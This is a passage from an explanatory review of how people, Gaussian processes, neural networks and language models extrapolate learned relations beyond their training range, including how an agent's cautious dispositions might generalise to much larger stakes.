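A radial kernel, such as exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²), assigns high similarity only to inputs that are close together. With this kernel, **K**⁻¹**y** is about (0.61, 3.78), but the similarity of 4 kilograms to the two training weights is only 0.0001 and 0.018. The prediction is therefore 0.07 centimeters, close to the prior mean of zero. With a prior mean of 3 centimeters, the average of the training outputs, the prediction would have been about 3 centimeters instead.

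A learner who is unsure which kernel is right should average the two predictions, weighting each by the probability that its kernel is right. The last column of the table shows this average for a learner who gives the linear kernel a probability of 80 percent after seeing the two examples.

| Weight | Linear kernel | Radial kernel | 80/20 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg (in training) | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |
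| 1.5 kg | 3.0 cm | 3.4 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 2 kg (in training) | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 3 kg | 6 cm | 1.4 cm | 5.1 cm |
| 4 kg | 8 cm | 0.07 cm | 6.4 cm |
| 10 kg | 20 cm | 0 cm | 16 cm |

Both kernels reproduce the training examples exactly, and their predictions between those examples differ by less than half a centimeter. At 10 kilograms, one predicts 20 centimeters and the other predicts zero. The mixture's predictions keep rising but fall below the line, much as the students' predictions did at high doses.

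Lucas and colleagues mixed four kernels, with prior weights in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01 for rising lines, falling lines, quadratic curves and other smooth curves. Training then raises the weight of whichever kernels made the examples more probable. The prior favours lines so strongly that their full model extends the straight line almost perfectly. It therefore does not explain why the students fell short of that line.

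At first the mixture also did badly on the arch. Its extrapolations had a correlation of only 0.51 with the students', probably because the best single line through a symmetrical arch is horizontal. Lucas and colleagues then let the model divide the examples among several relations, with nearby examples more likely to share one, and the correlation rose to 0.96, the same as EXAM's. This suggests that people expect lines to hold locally but don't need one line to fit everything they have seen.

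These correlations make all the models look somewhat better than they are, because a correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, not whether one is consistently too steep or too high. Even the linear kernel alone scored 0.97 on the exponential curve. One clear advantage of the Gaussian process models over EXAM is that they used a single group of settings for all three relations, while EXAM's two settings were fitted to each relation separately. But Lucas and colleagues changed the settings again to account for overlapping lines and chains of learners.

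People can also continue some patterns that the four kernels don't cover. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) asked 40 people to extend a sawtooth. Some continued the teeth plausibly, but a Gaussian process with a flexible kernel, trained on the same points, soon returned to its prior mean. One could add a kernel for repeating patterns, as Lucas and colleagues suggest for waves, but the model would then need another kernel for each new kind of pattern that people prove able to continue.

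### Is it reasonable to expect a line?

Lucas and colleagues call their model rational. It shows that people's answers follow sensibly from a strong preference for rising lines, but not that the preference itself is sensible. They took the 8 to 1 ratio of rising to falling lines from the chains of learners in *Iterated learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky), which is part of the reason the model later reproduces the drift towards rising lines in those chains.

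Ideally, a learner's expectations would match how often each kind of relation occurs in the world. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can count these relations, because any count would depend on which ones people noticed. But they argue that linear relations are common in everyday life. For example, an object's height is roughly proportional to its width across many sizes, and many relations between force, mass, speed and time are linear if the other quantities stay fixed.

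Any smooth curve is nearly straight at close range, which is a stronger argument for lines than how common they are. For the arch in the 1997 experiment, a tangent drawn from the edge of the training range is wrong by *h*²/12 at a distance *h* beyond that edge. The table compares this error with the error from repeating the last known answer.

| Distance beyond the training range | Error of the straight line | Error of the flat answer |
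|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 19 |
| 29 | 70 | 167 |

The line is the better choice at every distance here, and it is excellent for short steps. But its error grows with the square of the distance, and for a relation that levels off, a flat answer would eventually be more accurate. Extrapolating in a straight line can therefore work well just outside people's experience and fail badly further out. *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024) reports one such failure, in which people neglect how much a trend can speed up. For example, an unexpected rise in carbon dioxide emissions could accelerate warming.

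A reasonable expectation should also change with experience. Wilson and colleagues gave people a series of relations to extend and inferred from their answers which kernel they seemed to be using. In one series, which combined waves with linear trends, the ten participants appeared to expect linear trends more as they went on. In another, the twenty participants became more accurate but still overestimated how far the influence of each known point reached. The samples are small, but they suggest that people adjust their expectations to experience only partly.

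The choice of kernel also determines how confident a learner should be. With the linear kernel and two exact examples, the spring learner has no uncertainty at 10 kilograms, or at 1,000. The only remaining doubt is whether the relation is a line. More examples between 1 and 2 kilograms would do little to settle that, because most smooth relations look straight over so short a span.

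## Which neural networks continue in a straight line, and which level off?

How a neural network extrapolates depends heavily on its activation function, a fixed curve that every unit applies. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through the activation function. The output becomes an input to the next layer, and the last layer adds everything up into a prediction. Without activation functions, the whole network would compute a straight line.

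The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns a total of *z* into max(0, *z*), so its output is zero for negative totals and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The sigmoid, the logistic function from the first section, runs from 0 to 1.

### Two tiny networks

Suppose a spring stretches by 2 centimeters per kilogram up to 5 kilograms, then stiffens and stretches by 1 centimeter per kilogram. Two ReLU units can reproduce this exactly:

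*f*(*x*) = 2 max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 5)

A single tanh unit comes within half a centimeter everywhere between 0 and 10 kilograms:

*g*(*x*) = 17 tanh(*x*/7.5)

| Weight | ReLU network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg | 5.0 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 5 kg | 10.0 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 10 kg (end of training) | 15.0 cm | 14.8 cm |
| 20 kg | 25.0 cm | 16.8 cm |
| 100 kg | 105.0 cm | 17.0 cm |

At 100 kilograms, one ReLU unit contributes 200 and the other subtracts 95. Neither unit switches on or off above 5 kilograms, so every further kilogram adds 2 − 1 = 1 centimeter. The tanh unit's input is 100/7.5 = 13.3, where tanh is practically 1, so its prediction stays at 17. These weights are hand-picked, and a network that learned its own weights might bend in other places.

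### Why ReLU networks run straight

A ReLU network consists of finitely many straight pieces, so it must run straight eventually, but the last bend could lie far outside the training range. The founding result on this question is a theorem that Xu and colleagues proved in 2020. Take any direction **v** from the origin, go out a distance *t*, and then take a further step *h*. As *t* grows,

*f*(*t***v** + *h***v**) − *f*(*t***v**) → β*h*

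where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction. To bring the slope within ε of β, *t* only has to be of the order of 1/ε, so going twice as far out roughly halves the largest possible error.

The theorem assumes a two-layer network trained to minimize squared error in the "neural tangent kernel regime", where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Its predictions, averaged over random starting weights, then follow the formula **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y** from the previous section, with a kernel that depends only on the architecture.

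At a distance *t* in direction **v**, a unit with weights **w** and bias *b* is active if **w**·**v** + *b*/*t* is positive. When *t* is large, the bias hardly matters, so only units with **w**·**v** very close to zero can still switch on or off. Their share shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. Since the slope is a sum over the active units, it settles at the same rate.

Real networks are finite and learn in steps of ordinary size, so Xu and colleagues also tested more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the training range outward, and fitted a straight line to them. More than 96 percent of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. The paper's main text describes this result as "always". The 0.99 threshold is demanding, since a quadratic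 would score only about 0.95 over the same stretch and a square root about 0.98. Wu and colleagues later extended the theorem to fully connected ReLU networks with more layers.

### A straight line with the wrong slope

A network that continues in a straight line can still extrapolate a linear relation incorrectly if it learns the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network in the same regime recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough examples, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. A cube of any size centered on the origin is enough. Two carefully chosen examples per dimension also suffice, one on each side of the origin along each axis.

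The one-dimensional case shows why both sides matter. Without biases, a ReLU network with one input can only represent functions of the form

*f*(*x*) = *p* max(0, *x*) + *q* max(0, −*x*)

Suppose the target is 2*x* and every training input is positive. Training sets *p* to 2 but never changes *q*, because the units that determine it output zero on every training example. If *q* starts at zero, the network predicts 0 at *x* = −10, where the correct answer is −20.

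Xu and colleagues tested this with linear targets in up to 32 dimensions. The training inputs ranged from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10, and the test inputs ranged as widely as −50 to 50. Networks extrapolated well when their training data covered every direction. Errors were much larger when the researchers fixed one dimension at 0.1 during training, or restricted one or more dimensions to only positive or only negative values.

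The dimension held at 0.1 resembles training in which the stakes hardly vary. For the agent from the first section, the score for the cautious choice rises by 1.1 with each tenfold increase in the stakes. If all the training examples involve sums between $90 and $110, the probability of caution rises only from 0.896 to 0.904, and it would take roughly ten thousand recorded choices at each end of that range to tell the difference from chance. A network that gave caution the same probability at all stakes would fit the training data almost as well, but at a billion dollars it would choose recklessly one time in ten, while the agent would do so one time in twenty thousand.

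More examples from the same band would help very little, but a few at $1 and $10,000 would help a great deal. The experiments with one-sided data suggest a related problem for an agent that trains only on gains. If gains are positive inputs and losses are negative ones, the theorem does not guarantee how the agent will behave when it could lose money.

Missing combinations matter as well as missing values. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Similarly, if large sums appear only in textbook puzzles, the data cover large sums and realistic situations separately, but not the direction in which both increase together.

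### Why tanh and sigmoid networks level off

The associative learning model in the last section saturated because its units responded only to nearby doses. Tanh and sigmoid units also respond to distant inputs, but their responses level off. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proved that a single-input network of these units therefore levels off too, however many layers it has.

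The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Each unit in the first layer receives a total of *wx* + *b*, which grows in size without limit as *x* grows, unless *w* is zero. Tanh approaches 1 or −1 with an error of at most 2e^(−2|*z*|), so every first-layer output approaches a constant exponentially fast. The second layer then receives nearly constant inputs. Since tanh is never steeper than 1 and the sigmoid never steeper than 1/4, the second layer can't magnify the remaining changes by more than a fixed factor, so its outputs also approach constants. The same argument applies to every later layer and to the final sum. If training ended at *b*, then for some constants *C* and κ the prediction satisfies

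|*f*(*x*) − *f*∞| ≤ *C*e^(−κ(*x* − *b*))

This result requires no assumptions about training, unlike the theorem for ReLU networks. But it doesn't specify how soon the leveling begins, because *C* and κ depend on the weights. For example, the unit tanh(*x*/7.5) is nearly flat at 20 kilograms, while tanh(*x*/750) is still almost straight at 100.

A network can level off at a value beyond those in its training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a sigmoid network on *y* = *x*² for inputs from −3 to 3, where the largest output is 9. Its predictions kept rising outside that range and leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The limits differ because each is the sum of the saturated units' contributions, and different units contribute at each end.

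### The units in today's language models

Many language models have used a smoother version of ReLU called GELU, which turns a unit's total input *z* into *z*Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. The output is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large and positive. One might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side of the training range and flatten on the other.

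Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks, with between 4 and 128 hidden units, on *y* = *x*² from −3 to 3. Outside that range, the output of 14 of them kept growing in both directions. Units with positive input weights are active on the right and units with negative ones on the left, and fitting a symmetrical target generally requires both kinds. In one network with 64 hidden units, 34 had positive weights and 30 had negative ones. Its slopes far from the data were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the true slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the training range. At 200 and −200 it predicted about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both is 40,000. In the other network, all the input weights had ended up positive, so the output went flat on the left.

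Newer language models mostly use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums together after passing one of them through an activation function. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, wrote out what an active gated unit with a single input contributes:

*D*(*Gx* + *g*)(*Ux* + *u*)

The capital and small letters are learned constants. Multiplying out the brackets gives an *x*² term, so a layer of gated units consists of quadratic pieces instead of straight ones. SwiGLU is a gated unit common in models such as LLaMA and Qwen. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for SwiGLU along any ray from the origin on which both weighted sums keep increasing.

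This growth may not be essential to what the models learn. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a gate that peaks and then falls back to zero. Suppressing the response to large totals in already trained SwiGLU models made them worse, but models trained from the start with the other gate learned at nearly the same rate as SwiGLU models. So two language models could improve almost identically during training even though their units respond in opposite ways to extreme inputs.

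Layer normalization can also stop the growth. It rescales a layer's activity to a standard average and spread, so an input a thousand times larger need not cause activity a thousand times larger. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that if an infinitely wide, fully trained network has one such step anywhere, its prediction, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a fixed bound however extreme the input.

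In the formula **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y**, training fixes **K**⁻¹**y**, so only **k**, the kernel's values for the new input and each training input, changes with the new input. In an ordinary ReLU network, those values grow with the size of the input, but with layer normalization they stay below a fixed limit. Ziomek and colleagues confirmed the difference in networks with two layers of 128 units, trained on a wave, a straight line and a quadratic. The plain ReLU networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalization soon leveled off, even when trained on the straight line.

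The guarantee depends on training as well as on architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large predictions elsewhere. Ordinary training from random weights doesn't lead to such weights, at least for infinitely wide networks.

Language models use layer normalization or something similar throughout, so unlimited growth is less likely than it would be with their gated units alone. In networks with many inputs, predictions can even return to a default (see the next section). A language model receives a sum of money as digits or words, so a billion dollars is not simply a larger input than fifty dollars.

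### Building in another curve

Building a different operation into a network can change how it continues beyond the training range. Wu and colleagues proved that a very wide polynomial network, which multiplies the outputs of *N* layers together, continues as a polynomial of degree at most *N*. Like ReLU networks on linear targets, networks that multiply two layers' outputs recover a quadratic exactly if the data include both sides of every axis. When Wu and colleagues trained a network with this kind of multiplication on only positive inputs, it failed on the sum of two squares.

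Too much flexibility also hurts extrapolation. When Xu and colleagues used *z*² as the activation function, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratics well but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. They did better with networks that find the shortest route between two points. The standard method adds the length of each road to the distance already covered and keeps the smallest total. If taking the minimum is built into the network, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks built this way predicted well on larger maps with longer roads. Networks that took sums instead of minimums did much worse.

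It is harder to build networks that continue repeating patterns. Earlier work had shown that ReLU networks trained on a wave diverge beyond the training range, while tanh networks settle to a constant. The "snake" activation function, *z* + sin²(*az*), was meant to fix this by including a wave whose frequency *a* the network can learn. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate waves. Training often made *a* so large that the resulting fine ripple served as a straight line. Even a single snake unit trained to reproduce a snake curve with *a* = 1, with its own *a* starting between 0.7 and 1.3, usually got stuck at a wrong frequency nearby.

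Recurrent networks, which predict each value from the ones before it, did better, although their waves drifted or faded with distance. Belcak and Wattenhofer got the best results from a population of simple networks. Each network has a candidate period *p* and takes as input the remainder after dividing *x* by *p*. Later networks inherit the periods of those that best predict held-back training data. With the right period, the remainder for every future input lies within the range covered in training, so the hard part of the extrapolation becomes interpolation.

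### Does a model have to compute the true rule?

Rocha and colleagues conclude from results like these that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. They call this criterion exactness at inference. They regard any other model as an approximation fitted to one region, and its accuracy there does not carry over to other regions.

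The criterion requires that the architecture be able to represent the rule exactly (representability) and that the data distinguish that rule from the others it could represent (observability). A ReLU network can represent |*x*| exactly, and if the training range includes the corner at zero, it extrapolates with almost no error. It could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them provides no information about the other forty-seven.

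Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with twelve hidden units on *x*² from −3 to 3. As the number of examples rose from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends the networks used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly improved the placement of the bends. They couldn't make the networks keep curving outside the range, because the architecture can't represent that. This supports the view that failures of extrapolation follow from the architecture and not just from too little data.

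The snake networks show that these two conditions are not enough. A snake unit can represent a snake curve exactly, and the training range contains many repetitions of the curve, but training usually ends at the wrong frequency. So there is a third condition, which is that the training procedure must find the rule.

Whether a model needs to be exact depends on how far the new cases lie outside the training range and how much error is tolerable. As with the arch in the last section, a tangent can be very accurate just outside the training range and useless far from it. If a learner follows *x*² up to 3 and continues along the tangent, 6*x* − 9, the error is 6 percent at 4, 25 percent at 6 and 97 percent at 200. Adcock and colleagues' guarantee for very smooth functions does not require an exact model either.

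An approximation can also stay accurate at any distance from the training data if the true relation levels off. Dakhmouche and Gorji's sigmoid networks had a mean squared error of 0.0018 when they extrapolated a tanh curve, compared with 0.218 for a quadratic and 1.172 for a sine wave. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge this exception but add that such a network has learned nothing about the region outside its data.

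A network's predictions can have the right general shape and still have a sizable error. In *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025), three networks learned two years of an exponential curve of soil settlement and then predicted the curve up to year ten. All three fitted the training data to within 2 or 3 millimeters. The typical error in the later years was 104 millimeters for the ReLU network, whose predictions grew without limit, and 32 millimeters for the tanh and sigmoid networks, whose predictions leveled off too early. An engineer might accept neither error, but a criterion that only separates exact models from inexact ones can't rank the networks by the size of their errors.

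For a disposition such as caution, even a large error in the score may hardly change the agent's choices. Suppose the score for the cautious choice should reach 15 at a billion dollars, but a straight-line continuation reaches only 9.9. The score is off by about a third, but the agent still almost always chooses cautiously.

The range of the training data is a stricter limit than what the network can represent, because many rules about conduct change at a threshold that the data may not reach. Consider the rule "ask a human before spending more than $10,000". A ReLU network can closely approximate the jump from not asking to asking, but if the training examples only go up to $100, they are also consistent with never asking.

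## When do neural networks fall back on a default answer?

Most of the networks whose outputs continue in a straight line or level off beyond the training range take one number as input, or a few dozen. Even a small color photograph contains thousands of numbers, and networks trained on photographs often extrapolate differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to drift towards the same answer whatever the image showed.

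That constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution from the first section. For *N* training examples with correct outputs *y*ᵢ and a loss function *L*, it is the value of *c* that minimizes

(1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*c*, *y*ᵢ)

For a network trained with squared error, the default answer, or optimal constant solution, is the mean of the training outputs. Classifiers usually learn from the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, and their default is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 70 percent of the training photographs show cats and 30 percent show dogs, the default is a 70 percent probability of a cat. Some networks predict a bell curve instead of a single number. Their default has the mean and variance of all the training outputs, so it is very uncertain.

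The networks that predicted bell curves gave larger variances for unfamiliar images. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just make every output smaller. Smaller outputs would move a classifier with equally common classes towards equal probabilities, which would look like reversion, but they would also mean smaller variances.

### How strong is the evidence?

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. For example, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches, or trained them on images of skin lesions from one country's patients and tested them on another's. The image networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use a mechanism called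 attention to weight each part of the input.

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that the test inputs came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution with all three loss functions and both architectures.

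Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set made of one distinctive subset of the training data would score high, even though the network would probably handle it well. The score also can't exceed 1, so it may not show how far test inputs lie beyond the training range. If every sum of money in a test is larger than every sum in training, the score could be close to 1 whether the new sums are ten times or a million times larger.

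The evidence is weaker for text than for images. The Amazon test set included only reviews that the network had misclassified, to make it more different from the training set. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the default.

The researchers also found two clear exceptions. One was adversarial images, which they had altered to increase the network's error as much as possible. A classifier of handwritten digits gave predictions further from the default on these than on ordinary digits. The other was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. It reverted to its default when the faces were blurred, but predicted higher and higher ages when specks of noise were added. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

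### How the signal fades

A representation is the list of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. A layer's biases are the same for every input, so all the information about a particular image passes through the weights.

Training tunes the weights to the few directions in which the training examples vary most. For example, a unit with weights (2, 0) and a bias of 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for a familiar image with the representation (3, 1). It gives only 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 for an unfamiliar image with the representation (0.5, 3.1), which is about as long but points mostly in a direction where the unit's weight is 0. Each later layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further, until the output depends mainly on the biases.

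Kang and colleagues checked each step in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of each representation lay in the directions the weights respond to, and the signal shrank in the later layers. When they replaced the signal with zero near the end of the network, the biases alone produced almost exactly the optimal constant solution. The two exceptions, adversarial images and noisy faces, also fit this account because both made the representations larger.

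Later work supports the first half of this mechanism. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles maps photographs of house numbers close to zero in its last layers. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) studies networks that learn some classes first and others later. Soon after an old class was removed from the training data, its average representation lay almost at right angles to the directions the network was using, as it does for a class the network was never trained on.

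Lanzillotta and colleagues also proved that weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, can then erase what is left. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a class's average representation shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. If ηλ is 0.00001, the average halves about every 69,000 steps. But the representations of individual images can still scatter widely around that average.

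A network's biases come to contain the best constant answer because a bias adds the same amount for every input, so all the training examples adjust it together. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that networks with biases but no activation functions learn this answer before they respond to differences between inputs, and they observed the same in convolutional networks. People who practiced a similar task for three days showed signs of the same early phase.

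Kang and colleagues' theorem covers a simplified case: a ReLU network with no biases, two classes, inputs of length at most 1, and training in infinitesimally small steps. If the network is deeper and wider than the task requires, each layer eventually passes on little more than a single direction. If the representations of unfamiliar inputs have only a small component along that direction in at least one layer, the theorem gives a low upper bound on the average size of the output. In a version with a bias in the last layer, the bias depends only on the labels of the training examples that are hardest for the network to classify.

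The proof does not show that unfamiliar inputs will have little component along the direction. Kang and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis supported by their measurements. The proof is also limited because the bias matches the optimal constant solution only if the hardest examples contain the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

### When the default is to abstain

If developers know what the default will be, they can try to make it a safe one. Kang and colleagues tested this with networks that could name the class of an image or abstain. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, -4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. Each network learned to predict the reward for each option, and a program then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

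With ten equally common classes, a guess that ignores the image is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining is worth 0, so a network that has fully reverted abstains, but partial reversion can be enough. If the network predicts a reward of 1 for the right class of a familiar image, and this prediction moves a fraction *s* of the way towards −3.5, it becomes 1 − 4.5*s*. Abstaining is better once *s* exceeds 0.22.

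An ordinary classifier has a different default. All its training labels are classes, so its optimal constant solution never includes abstaining, and it still predicts a class however unusual the images become.

On four image datasets, reward-predicting networks and ordinary classifiers earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often and their advantage in reward grew. This comparison favors them, since nothing in the ordinary classifiers' training rewarded abstaining. A stricter comparison used a near-ideal policy that was given the rewards and had its confidence adjusted on the unfamiliar images themselves. The reward-predicting networks earned less than this policy, but the gap was much smaller than their lead over the ordinary classifiers.

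Whether the default is cautious depends on both the rewards and the mix of classes in training, as the same calculation shows when applied to other mixes.

| Training images | Average reward of the best constant guess | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally common classes | −3.5 | Abstain |
| Two equally common classes | −1.5 | Abstain |
| One class makes up 90 percent | +0.5 | Name that class |

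Kang and colleagues describe the optimal constant solution as the most cautious prediction. In the last row, this prediction is still sensible for someone who can't see the image, but it leads to a bold action, because a network trained mostly on one class would confidently name that class when shown something it had never seen.

### Longer inputs and different inputs

Rocha and colleagues argue that reversion is compatible with the theorem that ReLU networks become linear far from the training data, because the two results hold under different conditions. They expect the output to grow without limit in networks with few inputs, no normalization and no bound on their outputs. They expect a constant output when the outputs are probabilities, when normalization limits the activity inside the network, or when the input has many dimensions.

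The first of these conditions rules out unlimited growth but does not by itself produce reversion. The score behind a probability can still rise linearly, which makes the classifier more and more certain instead of returning its predictions to the class frequencies. Rocha and colleagues themselves cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

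The number of input dimensions is another part of the explanation. Two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions are nearly at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√*n*. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, *n* is 3,072 and the cosine is about 0.02. Real photographs are more alike than random directions, but a strange image can still be about equally unlike every training image. Ziomek and colleagues point out that in very many dimensions, the kernel of a wide ReLU network is roughly constant, provided the input vectors are not too long.

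A short calculation shows why a constant kernel leads to reversion. Suppose the kernel has the value *c* for any two different inputs and *c* + *d* for an input paired with itself. The prediction formula **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y** then reduces to

*Nc* / (*Nc* + *d*) × (mean of the training outputs)

With 1,000 examples and *c* = *d*, the prediction for any new input is 99.9 percent of the training mean, the constant that minimizes squared error.

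Kang and colleagues' theorem limits inputs to a length of 1. This limit matters because multiplying every input number by 1,000 in a ReLU network without biases, including the one in the theorem, multiplies the output by 1,000. Input size was also limited in their experiments, which changed the content, style or quality of images whose pixels can't exceed full brightness. The theorem about straight lines instead increases the input's length while keeping its direction fixed.

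The two results mostly concern different kinds of novelty. A network may fall back on a default answer when an input points in a new direction, but extrapolate linearly when an input lies much farther out in a familiar direction. Evidence that networks fall back on a default for strange images is therefore weak evidence about how they will respond to a familiar kind of gamble with much larger sums.

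Normalization is neither necessary nor sufficient for reversion. Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with no normalization, with layer normalization, and with batch normalization, which rescales activity across a batch of examples. The signal faded in much the same way in all three. Ziomek and colleagues' single-input networks had layer normalization, but their outputs leveled off without returning to the training mean.

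Limiting the output, as layer normalization does, can still improve accuracy. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. The networks explained about 50 percent of the variation among the larger proteins with layer normalization and 31 percent without it. On new proteins in the training size range, the figures were about 60 and 58 percent, so a test on those proteins alone would have shown little difference.

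Rocha and colleagues consider reversion to a default answer more dangerous in some respects than unlimited growth in the output, because people are less likely to suspect a failure when the answer is middling and plausible than when it is absurdly large.

### What transformers do

Results from recent experiments with transformers vary more than the reversion hypothesis predicts. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained small transformers to infer a mathematical relation from examples. Each prompt gave several inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input whose output the network had to predict. When the relation is a straight line, two examples are enough to determine the answer exactly.

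In training, the slope and intercept of each line lay between −1 and 1. Naim and colleagues then widened this range and measured the mean squared error. The last column below shows the calculated error for a network that always answers zero, the best constant answer for this training data.

| Range of slope and intercept | Standard transformer | Trained without final normalization | Always answering zero |
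|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (training) | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 1.8 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 11 |
| −10 to 10 | 27 | 36 | 44 |

The transformers did much worse than the simple formula for a line, which stays exact at every range, but better than a network that had fully reverted. When Naim and colleagues made the new input itself very large, the predictions settled at fixed upper and lower limits, regardless of the examples in the prompt. This is saturation, because reversion would have brought the predictions to zero.

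Naim and colleagues proved that the normalization step just before the output limits how large the predictions can become. Normalization inside the network is not enough to limit them, because transformers also have connections that carry a layer's input past the normalized part unchanged. But removing the final step from the start of training did not help the network to extrapolate, as the third column shows. Attention may be another cause. When the new input came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the first layer's attention was so concentrated that the network was in effect using fewer than two items from the prompt. Spreading attention more evenly did not solve the problem either.

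TabPFN is a transformer trained on millions of artificial datasets to make predictions from a table of examples. In *TabPFN* (2025), the network kept predicting roughly the last output in the table beyond the range of those examples, while Gaussian process regression on the same data soon returned to its prior mean of zero.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, argue that the representations in such networks eventually collapse to a single direction that does not depend on the input. The output would then be constant, as in reversion. But their theorem requires the representations of unfamiliar inputs to be very nearly at right angles to those of familiar ones, and this condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. Because the condition is based on worst cases, its failure doesn't rule out collapse, but it does mean that the theorem has little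 bearing on moderately unfamiliar data.

A fine-tuned language model's default answer may reflect a subset of its training examples rather than the average of all of them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that on unfamiliar questions, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model drifted towards the kind of answer it had learned to give to the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

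## Do language models extend relations the way people do?

A language model can learn a numerical relation from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The user lists a few inputs with their outputs and adds a new input, and the model writes the missing output. This is called in-context learning, and it lets researchers give a language model almost the same task that DeLosh and colleagues gave their students.

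A language model has two training ranges: the examples in the prompt and the text it learned from earlier. An input of 10,000 may be far outside the range of the examples, but numbers that large are common in text. We can therefore learn from experiments with prompts how a model continues a pattern, but much less about how it handles situations unlike anything in its training.

Early studies tested models on inputs close to the examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers from scratch to infer linear relations, and they became about as accurate as the standard statistical method. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, tested GPT-3, which had no special training for the task. Before it saw any data, GPT-3 expected rising lines with an intercept near zero, much as people do. After two tasks with steeply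 falling lines, it expected falling lines instead. All the inputs lay between 0 and 100, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-3 would have returned to its original expectation outside that range, as people did in Byun's study.

### Far beyond the examples

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) tested predictions much further outside the range of the examples. A language model was given two points between −5 and 5 and asked for the outputs at 40 inputs from 10 to 10,000, each in a separate prompt. Its predictions broadly followed the line when the relation was linear, and went to zero, as a bell curve does, when the relation was a bell curve. The model was therefore not falling back on a single default answer for both relations.

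However, the prompt named the type of relation, and Lei and Cooper tried only three lines and three bell curves. The result shows that the model can follow a stated rule a long way, but doesn't show what it would do without being told. Naming the wrong type pulled predictions away from the truth. With no examples at all, the answers still formed orderly trends, such as straight lines, that could persist up to 10,000. So language models, like people, may default to a sloping line.

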